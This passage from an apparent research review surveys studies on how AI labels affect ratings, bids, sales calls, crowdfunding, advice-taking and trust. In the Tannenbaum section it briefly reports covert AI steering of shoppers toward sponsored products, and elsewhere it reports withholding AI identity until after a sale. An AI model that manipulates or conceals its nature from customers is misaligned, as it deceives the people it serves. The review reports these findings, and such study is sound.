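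A random draw set the price, either in cents or in minutes. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as the price got the ending and paid the price drawn, not the amount they had bid. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, and it makes an honest bid the best one. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader:

- If she bids 30 and the price comes out at 25, she must pay 25 cents for something worth 20 to her, and she loses 5.
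- If she bids 10 and the price comes out at 15, she misses the chance to buy it for 5 cents less than it is worth to her.
- If she bids 20, she buys whenever the price is 20 or less and never when it is more, so neither mistake can happen.

A participant's bid decides whether she gets the item but not how much money or work she gives for it, so she gains nothing by bidding more or less than it is worth to her. Participants in *PRISM-X* (2026), who bid for AI subscriptions under a similar rule, read in their instructions that no bid would change the price. In Abel and Johnson's study, the amount drawn was one minute of typing, and 542 people had offered enough to read the ending.

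The AI label lowered the story's overall rating by 0.28 SD. Ratings fell most for whether the narrator sounded authentic (0.79 points out of 10) and whether the story deserved to appear in a top literary journal (0.78). Bids barely changed. People who believed Brown had written the story offered an average of 18 cents and 2.34 minutes, and those who knew ChatGPT had written it offered 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes less. The second group also spent about four seconds less on the first part, out of 162. They were somewhat less likely to remember who had said a particular line, so they may have read less carefully.

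Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for a human's story, and 1.5% said this of an AI's. The most common reasons for preferring a human were that human writing is more meaningful (81.1%) and that writers need to earn a living (63.9%). Among people who said they preferred a human, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation and reading time by 0.2 standard deviations. But they bid almost the same amount of money and time under both labels.

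### Why ratings and bids come apart

Part of the gap between the label's effects on ratings and bids is expected even if bids follow ratings. In Abel and Johnson's data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher, so a label that lowers ratings by 0.28 SD should lower bids by about 1.3 cents. The study's margin of error was about 2.5 cents either way, so it could not distinguish that drop from no drop. The results make it unlikely that the label cut bids by more than about 15%, but they are weak evidence that the label affects ratings and payments differently. The link between ratings and money may be even weaker for other kinds of text. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) found no significant relationship between how 117 people rated the style of AI-written text and what they bid for access to the model behind it.

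Ratings are also what economists call cheap talk, because people give up nothing by making them. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. That is twice the share in Abel and Johnson's study, where people answered after bidding on a particular story. People can use a survey answer to express support for human artists, and those who give a work a low mark for "authentic" may just be repeating the label. A bid for the story's ending, however, mostly reflects curiosity about what the professor will do.

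The timing of the bids probably mattered as well. Participants had read most of the story when they made an offer, and they wanted to know how it ended. In a bookshop, an AI label would affect the earlier decision about whether to start reading. Abel and Johnson point to reading time as a partial answer to this concern, since a reader put off by the label could have skimmed from the first line. But these readers, unlike shoppers, were paid to take part. All of them had also read Brown's biography, which may have lent the AI's story some of his standing.

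The bids were also private, so participants could not use them to signal anything to other people, whereas someone who buys a human-made print can hang it on the wall and tell visitors about the artist. Many participants said they cared about writers' livelihoods, but the cents they gave up did not go to a writer.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether buyers will pay more when the money does reach a human maker. They created a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Some people designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and another AI designed games by instructing the same agent without human input. Buyers then bid up to a dollar, under the same kind of payment rule, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. Buyers who did not know the designer bid 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for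 human-designed ones, and buyers who did know bid 6.0 cents more. Telling buyers that their bid would go to the human designer made no difference. Buyers correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of games, so they had noticed the labels.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a label can leave payment unchanged, but the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six cents on the comparison between labeled and unlabeled games, so the study could have missed a modest preference for human work. The human label also said that the designer had "worked with an AI". Raj and colleagues found that readers mark down collaboration as heavily as AI authorship, so buyers may have seen both labeled games as AI products. A one-minute game of falling blocks is also not the sort of personal expression for which people most want a human maker.

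### Shops where the label seems to matter

AI-generated work appears to do much worse in sales records. CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models, began accepting AI-generated models in about 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that they make up about 17% of uploads but only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. These figures don't control for quality or price, so architects and game designers may have avoided the AI models because they were worse.

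Steam, the largest PC game store, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. One analysis covered nearly 10,000 games released between January and October 2025, about 21% of which carried a disclosure. Those games averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the others, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. The analysts used reviews as a stand-in for sales, which Steam does not publish. The gap remained after they controlled for genre, release timing, developer experience and publisher support, and was around 53% according to PC Gamer.

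None of these controls measures how good a game is. Developers in a hurry may use AI art and also leave bugs unfixed, and the bugs would then drive players away even if they never read the disclosure. The analysis that PC Gamer reports found no AI effect among low-quality games and a severe one among games with high potential. That pattern fits a stigma against AI better than general carelessness, but it depends on how well the analysts predicted a game's potential.

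A better comparison comes from a digital art platform that first required artists to disclose AI use, then began to detect and label AI images automatically from their metadata. Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, compared the periods before and after each change and found that works without a label received more engagement and sold better once automatic labeling began. Buyers apparently preferred these works because they took the missing label as a sign that a human made them. Some were probably mistaken, because artists adapted to the detection rules and went back to evading the label.

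The lab and marketplace findings may both be correct. In the bidding experiments, people priced one work at a time, whereas buyers on Steam or an art platform choose among thousands of works at similar prices. There, a preference worth one cent is enough to decide between two otherwise equal works, so a label could shift many sales without noticeably changing what anyone would bid. Comparing works may also strengthen the preference itself. In the experiments in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, the penalty for AI-labeled art weakened substantially when people did not compare human and AI works directly.

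Believing that an image is AI-generated may also reduce demand, even when labels have little effect. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. Average demand differed little between these groups. Participants remembered the image's origin poorly, and many thought even the real photograph was synthetic. Demand was about ten percentage points lower among those who believed they had seen an AI image, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to suspect its pictures.

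People do pay less for AI-assisted work when they are judging a worker instead of buying a product. Across 11 studies with 3,846 participants, Kim (2025) found that people consistently gave less compensation to workers who used AI tools than to those who worked unaided. Setting a worker's pay involves judging what their effort deserves, and people think it deserves less when the worker used AI. By contrast, a reader bidding for the end of a story only has to decide whether they want to know what happens.

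## Do customers act differently when a seller says it is a machine?

Customers on a sales call judge the seller as well as the product. In the best-known field experiment on AI identity disclosure, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from people or from chatbots. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases were more than 79.7% lower than when it never said so.

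### A loan offer by telephone

Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, describes a study at a large online financial company in Asia. The customers had good credit scores and had repaid eleven of the twelve monthly instalments on a loan. The caller offered them a renewal on special terms that expired after 24 hours. The researchers compared workers from the bottom fifth of the call center's performance ranking, workers from the top fifth, and a chatbot. The chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the conversation, at the end, only after the customer had decided about the loan, or not at all.

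When customers were not told it was a machine, the chatbot sold as much as the top workers and four times as much as the weakest. Its voice was so convincing that 97% of customers did not notice it was a machine. Disclosure at the start cut its sales by about 80%, to roughly the level of the weakest workers.

More than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, but hang-ups alone cannot explain why sales fell by four fifths. If everyone who stayed on the line had bought at the usual rate, sales would have fallen by only a little over half. Those who stayed must therefore have bought less than half as often as usual.

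Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and were curt with it, even though it sold as well as the firm's best people when customers did not know. Customers who heard the disclosure first did not know its sales record. In 2019 people mostly knew automated callers as recordings and phone menus, so it was reasonable to expect this one to be bad. Prior experience with AI softened the effect, which is what we would expect if customers were guessing at quality.

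The timing of the disclosure mattered a great deal. Disclosing after the customer had decided reduced sales only slightly, while disclosing at the end of the conversation reduced them more. Leeuwis advises marketers to disclose after the decision, but this preserves sales only because it comes too late to affect them. Sales figures also don't measure how customers feel afterward, and people reacted badly when De Freitas and colleagues told them late about a robot employee.

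All of this happened at one firm, with one product, a tight script and unsolicited calls. A machine that calls and urges someone to borrow money by tomorrow resembles a scam, which may explain some of the hang-ups. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, drew a broader conclusion and named customer pushback as the main reason companies did not use chatbots more.

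### Truck drivers and borrowers

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to randomly assign 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from the platform's chatbot dispatcher. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond.

In some calls the chatbot used interjections and filler words, as people do. These raised the probability of a response by more than 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1%. Drivers also gave more information to the chatbot that sounded human. The filler words still improved calls when the chatbot disclosed its identity. A company can thus offset some of the negative effect of disclosure by making the chatbot sound more human, which is a problem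 for anyone who wants disclosure to change how people treat it.

The 11% is not directly comparable with the 79.7%, because Xu and colleagues measured responses, and a driver can respond and still refuse the load. The closer comparison is with the 56% of borrowers who hung up, and the drivers reacted far more mildly. They had more reason to listen, because they already used the platform and the call might bring them paid work, whereas the lender was asking its customers to take on debt.

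Studies of debt collection have found effects in both directions. In a randomized field experiment, Ma, Tan and colleagues varied whether text-message reminders to borrowers came from an AI or a human sender, and what information the messages contained. Repayment was highest when the sender was an AI and the message did not identify the borrower personally. The researchers suggest that such a message felt less intrusive but still worked as a deterrent. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was substantially less effective than human callers at collecting debts by telephone. Handing the borrower to a human six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom only humans had called.

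The telephone study compares two kinds of caller, so it cannot separate the effect of borrowers' beliefs about the machine from the effect of how well it argued. A text reminder doesn't require skill in arguing, and borrowers may find it less embarrassing to hear about a debt from a machine.

### Sellers that always disclose

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest trial of a disclosed AI seller. Tannenbaum's firm, which published the paper in October 2026, sells Javo, one of the two AI sales agents tested. Between May and September, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or, on 20 of the sites, the usual human chat staff. Both AI agents opened every conversation with "I'm an AI shopping assistant," so the trial shows how well a disclosed agent sells but not how the disclosure affects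 sales.

Visitors whose pages offered Javo spent 10.0% more on average than visitors with no agent, with a margin of about five points either way. On the sites with human staff, 11.26% of people who started a chat with Javo bought something or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who started a chat with a person. Customers rated the two almost equally, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

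These figures are hard to reconcile with a loss of four fifths. If disclosure still cut conversions by that much, an undisclosed Javo would have converted about 55% of its chats, five times the rate of experienced human staff. There is also no sign that the greeting kept many people who dislike machines out of the chat, which would have removed them from the count. About 8% of visitors wrote to Javo, compared with 5.8% who wrote to human staff, though the first figure covers all the sites and the second only those with staff.

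Visitors also bought 21.6% more often after chatting with Javo than after chatting with the GPT-5.2 agent, which had the same greeting. An agent's sales skill can evidently matter a good deal even when customers know from the start that it is a machine.

Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and reports no study registration or independent statistical review. The paper also gives two limits for how far Javo could fall short of human staff and still count as equal, 10% in the plan and 7% in the results. This does not change the finding, because the lower end of the estimated range was 5% below the human staff, within both limits. The greeting told shoppers what they were talking to but not whose products it might favor. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that shoppers mostly fail to notice covert steering toward sponsored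 products.

Job applicants, like customers, can walk away from a machine. In *Voice AI in Firms*, independent researchers Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. At the start of every interview, Anna AI disclosed that it was an AI, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, the main comparisons use the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI.

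About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, roughly a tenth of the share of borrowers who hung up on the lender's chatbot. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it, perhaps because they expected a machine to be more lenient. The AI and human groups were about equally likely to accept job offers and to recommend the firm. Applicants found the AI interviews less natural, but 3.30% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of the human group.

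Applicants in the AI group were also 12% more likely to receive an offer, but recruiters made those decisions, so the figure is weak evidence of how applicants feel about machines. Applicants who hang up lose a chance at a job, so the 5% who did probably understates how many disliked being interviewed by an AI. The 78% who chose the AI recruiter are stronger evidence, because they could have chosen a human with no obvious disadvantage. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

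Customers sometimes suspect that a human agent is a bot. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long randomized trial by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas that covered more than 250,000 online customer chats. AI suggested replies for 138 human agents, who answered 22% faster and whose messages scored higher for empathy. The trial did not test disclosure. But when a chatbot had already failed to solve a customer's problem and handed over to a person, a very fast reply made the customer suspect another bot. In those chats, slower replies improved customers' mood. A company that doesn't disclose its use of AI can therefore still face customers' negative reactions to bots, even when they are talking to human staff.

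### Kickstarter's rule

In August 2023 Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects that mostly do not exist yet, began requiring creators to state in a section of the project page how they had used AI. The rule concerns disclosure of AI use rather than AI identity. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. They subtracted the change in funding for other projects from the change for AI-related ones, so that a general slump in crowdfunding would not be attributed to AI. By this measure, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers after the rule, which implies that the average backer also pledged about a fifth less.

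The notice probably did not cause the whole 39.8% drop. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by searching titles and descriptions for keywords such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". About 5,300 projects matched, but only 1,220 in the whole sample carried an AI disclosure. Even excluding projects that ended before the rule, most of the matches probably had no notice for backers to read. The 39.8% is therefore the drop for projects that mention AI, whether or not they carried a notice, and some of it may reflect growing impatience with AI products or a wave of poor ones. Funding for the two groups followed similar trends before the rule, but other changes at about the same time could still have contributed to the drop.

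What creators wrote in their disclosures seems to have mattered. Among projects that ended after the rule, those that described AI as central raised less than other disclosing projects. Specific or personal statements were associated with more money raised, and very enthusiastic ones with less. Even so, projects whose disclosures were clearer or more personal than most typically raised less than half as much as similar projects with no disclosure.

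Four small online experiments then directly tested the effect of the AI disclosure's wording. Participants read a project description with one of two versions of the disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

| What varied in the disclosure | Willingness to pledge, high version | Willingness to pledge, low version |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work AI did | 1.9 | 4.6 |
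| How clearly it explained the use of AI | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| How personal and sincere it sounded | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| How enthusiastic it was | 3.2 | 4.6 |

People who read that AI had done most of the work judged the creator less competent, and this accounted for most of the drop. Gushing statements made people suspect "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI. The differences are large, but only 266 people remained in the analysis, about 33 for each version, and nobody pledged real money. Everyone also saw some disclosure, so the experiments compare ways of disclosing rather than disclosure with silence. The results may still explain why Raj and colleagues' vague label, "a person using AI", hurt a story as much as "AI" did.

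### When disclosure costs a sale

The studies differ in who made the first move, in whether anyone varied the disclosure and in what counted as the outcome.

| Study | Who started the contact | Did disclosure vary? | Behavior measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The seller | Yes, at random | Loan renewals |
| Xu and colleagues | The platform | Yes, at random | Responses to a call |
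| Ma and colleagues | The lender | Yes, AI or human sender at random | Repayment |
| Wang and Liang | The backer | Yes, through a new rule, not at random | Pledges |
| Tannenbaum | The shopper, sometimes after an automatic greeting | No, the AI always disclosed | Purchases and leads |
| Jabarian and Henkel | The applicant | No, the AI always disclosed | Leaving the interview, choice of interviewer |

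Early disclosure does the most harm when the call is unsolicited and the listener has little reason to stay on the line. The borrowers had not asked to hear from the lender's chatbot, and when it began by saying it was a machine, they had a reason to hang up before it had shown what it could do. Anna AI disclosed just as early but lost few applicants, who had come for a job, so early disclosure is not harmful in itself.

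Doubts about a seller's competence can cost the seller money even when customers come of their own accord. Kickstarter backers chose to visit the site, but they were paying for something they could not inspect, so their opinion of the creator mattered more. A shopper who asks an agent about a sofa can check the answer against the product page in seconds, so they have less need to guess how good the agent is.

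The 79.7% figure also came from customers who almost all believed they were talking to a person. By contrast, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew afterward that they had been chatting with an AI, so a disclosure would have told them nothing new. But they were in a text-based study, and a good synthetic voice on an unexpected call may still fool people.

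None of these later studies repeated the loan experiment with a current voice model, and the law now makes that harder. Tannenbaum put the greeting in both AI versions partly because of California's bot disclosure law and European Union transparency rules that took effect in August 2026. A company that withheld disclosure from a random half of its customers could break such rules, so a clean estimate of the effect of disclosure with current models may take a while.

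The 2019 figure can therefore no longer be used to forecast sales in general. For a shopper who opens a chat window, the best guess is that disclosure reduces sales slightly or not at all. For an unsolicited call, disclosure probably still reduces sales, but the reduction could be anywhere from the drivers' 11% to the borrowers' 80%.

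## Do people trust and follow advice less when they know it comes from AI?

Unlike a borrower who hangs up on a chatbot's sales pitch, someone who asks for advice wants a good answer, so they have a reason to accept one from a machine if machines are good at the task. Experiments mostly support this. People follow advice labeled as coming from a machine less for some tasks and more for others, depending largely on how capable they think machines are.

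### Trusting, relying and relying wisely

Most of these experiments measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by what people do. A patient can report distrusting chatbots and still take the dose one suggested. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) uses two older terms for failures to do this. Misuse is relying on a system beyond its competence, and disuse is rejecting a system that would have helped. A label that makes people warier should reduce misuse and increase disuse, so whether lower reliance is good depends on the quality of the advice.

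Researchers usually measure reliance on numerical advice by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. They then calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, is told that it holds 140, and settles on 120. The gap between the guess and the advice was 40 and they moved 20, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight doesn't measure whether the advice made the estimate more accurate. With the same weight of 0.5, the person's error falls from 30 to 10 if the jar holds 130 sweets, but rises from 10 to 30 if it holds 90.

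When people choose between options, researchers can count how often they follow right advice and override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode about 39% of its wrong advice, but also about 28% of its right advice. With one version of the interface, they followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Out of 100 decisions, about 62 would be appropriate with the first version and 67 with the second, compared with 75 for someone who always followed the AI. Richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

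### Watching a model make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

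Three groups of participants first went through 15 practice cases, with feedback on their own predictions, the model's, or both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more cases, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who still trusts her own judgment after choosing a bad route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

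The pattern held in four studies that varied what people saw, including one in which the human forecaster was a stranger. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. In one study, the effect among people who had seen the model beat the human was too weak to distinguish from chance, but it appeared in a repeat with 1,036 people.

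These studies did not vary the label, as everyone knew which predictions came from the model. They are still often cited as evidence that people dislike machine advice in general. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human, so knowing that the source was a machine did not put people off until they had seen it make mistakes.

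### The same advice under two names

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The true weight was 164. They told half of them that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and the other half that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

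People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. For someone whose first guess was 20 pounds below the advice, that is a move of about nine pounds rather than six. The result was similar when 215 people predicted the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 people predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%).

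Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgement and decision making, who wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice, by 0.14 on average.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. The human advisers in the main experiments were anonymous strangers with no particular expertise, so the results do not show that people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor. When the researchers asked people what an algorithm was, 42% gave an answer about math, equations or calculations, but people today might think of something different when they hear "AI."

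The 2015 and 2019 results are compatible because the 2015 participants had seen a machine make mistakes and the 2019 participants had not. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggested explanation, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. That could fit the matchmaking task, but it doesn't fit the weight-guessing task, where participants were trying to win a prize for themselves.

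### Which tasks make people prefer a machine?

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI, by 0.27 SD, when they thought AI was more capable than humans at the task and the task did not need to be personalized. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 SD. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

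The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results further, after removing eight outliers.

| Do people think AI is more capable? | Do they think the task needs a personal approach? | Average preference for AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | No | −0.47 |

Results varied widely within each group. Even for the tasks that most favor AI, a new study could plausibly find anything from a slight aversion (−0.14) to a strong preference (+0.67). The pooled studies cover physical robots, hiring software and self-driving cars as well as advice, so they are better evidence of attitudes to AI in general than of the effect of labels.

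The newest studies on the supplement's list date from 2022, so the meta-analysis contains almost nothing about people's experience with ChatGPT and its successors. Language models can now do many tasks that people in 2018 would have thought impossible for a machine. If perceived capability drives the preference, some of those tasks probably now belong in the first row of the table.

People expressed a stronger preference for AI than their behavior showed. Creative writing showed the reverse pattern, as Abel and Johnson found that an AI label lowered readers' ratings but barely changed their bids. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making.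 Ratings of advice may therefore overstate how acceptable AI is to people who must act on the advice.

### Labels on advice from language models

Language models tend to write in a recognizable style, so people may react to the style of the advice as well as to its label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) separated the two by presenting each piece of financial advice in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the structured style of a certified planner and the chatty style of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. The 285 participants saw the advice with a correct label, a wrong label or none.

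People who saw no labels rated the expert's style above the AI's on eight of ten questions, including whether they would trust the advice and rely on it. Correct labels added little. Falsely labeling AI-style advice as coming from an expert or a forum raised its rating for overall quality by 0.42 SD compared with no label, and also raised its rating for how well it fitted the situation. Correct labels raised ratings of fit too, by 0.40 SD, so only the gain in overall quality looks like a benefit of hiding the AI. The false label did not reliably change whether people said they would rely on the advice, and nobody in the study made a real financial decision.

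Labels seem to affect stated trust more in medicine. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, in which participants rated AI-generated medical answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers. They still placed more trust in answers attributed to a doctor. The label "doctor assisted by AI" brought no significant improvement. As the study's title suggests, people may trust AI too much even when they trust it less than a doctor, and an average trust score can hide this.

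### Does a label protect people from wrong answers?

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of how labels affect people's ability to detect bad reasoning. They showed 32 comments on news stories to 505 Americans. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that Nepalese people should keep fearing snakes because the tradition has saved lives. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated each comment's logical accuracy on a five-point scale.

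| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about 3.84 whatever the label. Readers who thought a person had written the comments rated sound ones only about half a point above unsound ones, while the gap was about 1.3 points among readers who thought AI had written them. People who saw either label that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

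The human label made readers less careful, while the AI label made them no more careful than no label did. An AI label should therefore help most where people would otherwise assume a person was speaking, as Joos and colleagues' LinkedIn readers did when unsure. Nahar and colleagues' participants were unusually alert because they had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and people scrolling through comments may start out less skeptical.

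Nahar and colleagues' participants were as lenient toward work labeled "human with AI assistance" as toward work labeled "human". They took the first label to mean that AI had polished a human's ideas. In Raj and colleagues' story experiments, participants were not as lenient when the label was the vaguer "a person using AI".

People can also rely too much on advice that they know comes from AI. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered factual questions with or without advice from an AI that was usually wrong. Those with the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", made more mistakes and felt more confident. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without advice but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to abandon correct answers. The experiments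 compared AI advice with no advice, so they cannot show how people would have responded to the same wrong answers labelled as human. If participants knew that the adviser was AI, as the setup suggests, knowing this did not stop them from relying on it too much.

None of these experiments both varied the label and recorded whether people acted on a language model's wrong answers. Ratings of fallacies suggest that an accurate label prevents some misplaced trust. But there is no evidence here that the label helps people tell which AI answers are wrong, and a general warning about the source could lead them to reject good answers too.

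### Trusting a person who admits to using AI

The 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), with more than 5,000 participants, tested how disclosing AI use in one's own work affects trust. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

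Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked its output. People who often used AI still reacted badly to others who admitted using it. In the paper, published in OBHDP in 2025, the effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But staying silent was risky, because trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use.

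Glessmer reports that students trusted a teacher who had used AI for grading less than one who had used a teaching assistant, so delegation alone does not explain the loss of trust. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann argue that admitting to AI use makes people doubt that the person is working in the normal way, that they are committed to the job, and that the work reflects their own judgement. An experiment with invented scenarios and a replication supported this account. The doubts about commitment and judgement resemble the effort and expression explanations for why readers mark down an AI-written letter.

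Other studies agree that people often judge work more harshly when its maker admits to using AI, though not always.

- Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, had 786 people rate essays and stories by paid writers. Ratings fell when people learned that ChatGPT had written the first draft. Learning that a writer had worked alone made no significant difference.
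- Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins surveyed 547 people, who wanted writers to disclose AI use but penalized messages that AI had written or helped to write.
- *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, found that some disclosures of AI use cost trust and others did not.

All of this is weak evidence about identity disclosure, because the loss of trust falls on the person who used the AI. If a financial planner tells a client that ChatGPT wrote her retirement plan, the client may wonder what she is paying for and whether the planner read it. When a bank's chatbot announces that it is a chatbot, nobody has taken a shortcut, so the customer only has to decide whether the chatbot is any good. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a person who admitted to using AI even less than an AI that did the same task alone. If the loss of trust came only from doubts about AI,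 adding a human should not have reduced trust further.

Attitudes to AI play some part, since people who thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly to others who used it. But the size of the trust penalty for people who use AI can't be used to estimate the penalty for AI itself. For example, a company can't use an experiment on a professor who grades with AI to predict how many customers will trust its chatbot less after a notice that it is AI.

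### Does essentialism explain who follows a machine?

If people avoid AI advice because a machine lacks a human essence, they should avoid it most for moral and personal matters, and hardly at all for calculations. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. When people thought AI was more capable than humans, they preferred it for impersonal tasks (+0.27 SD) but preferred humans for tasks that needed a personal approach (−0.43 SD). The meta-analysis includes Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), but does not test moral tasks as a separate group.

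Lu gives a different reason for the aversion in personal matters. He told MIT that people want others to see them as unique, and they think AI works by rote and cannot grasp their circumstances. This is a belief about what machines can do, and it could change if an AI remembered a patient's history and used it well. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 frequent users, who trusted AI with emotional matters partly because personalization had made it familiar. These users had all chosen to use AI this way, so the interviews don't show whether personalization would build trust among people who would rather not.

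A more direct test goes against essentialism. Thirteen coders rated how far each of the 93 kinds of decision in the meta-analysis involved emotion. For tasks at which people thought AI more capable, their slight preference for AI was not reliably different from zero, whether the task was emotional (+0.18 SD) or not (+0.07). For the other tasks, they preferred humans about equally for emotional (−0.50) and unemotional ones (−0.53). Emotion therefore made almost no difference after accounting for perceived capability. People also preferred humans for impersonal tasks when they thought AI was worse at them, although a missing essence should matter little for such tasks.

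In the matchmaking experiment, participants also relied more on an algorithm's answer than on other people's, even though whether two people will be attracted to each other seems a very human question. The difference was nearly as large as when they guessed a man's weight. But they were predicting a stranger's feelings, and might have been less willing to let an algorithm choose their own partner.

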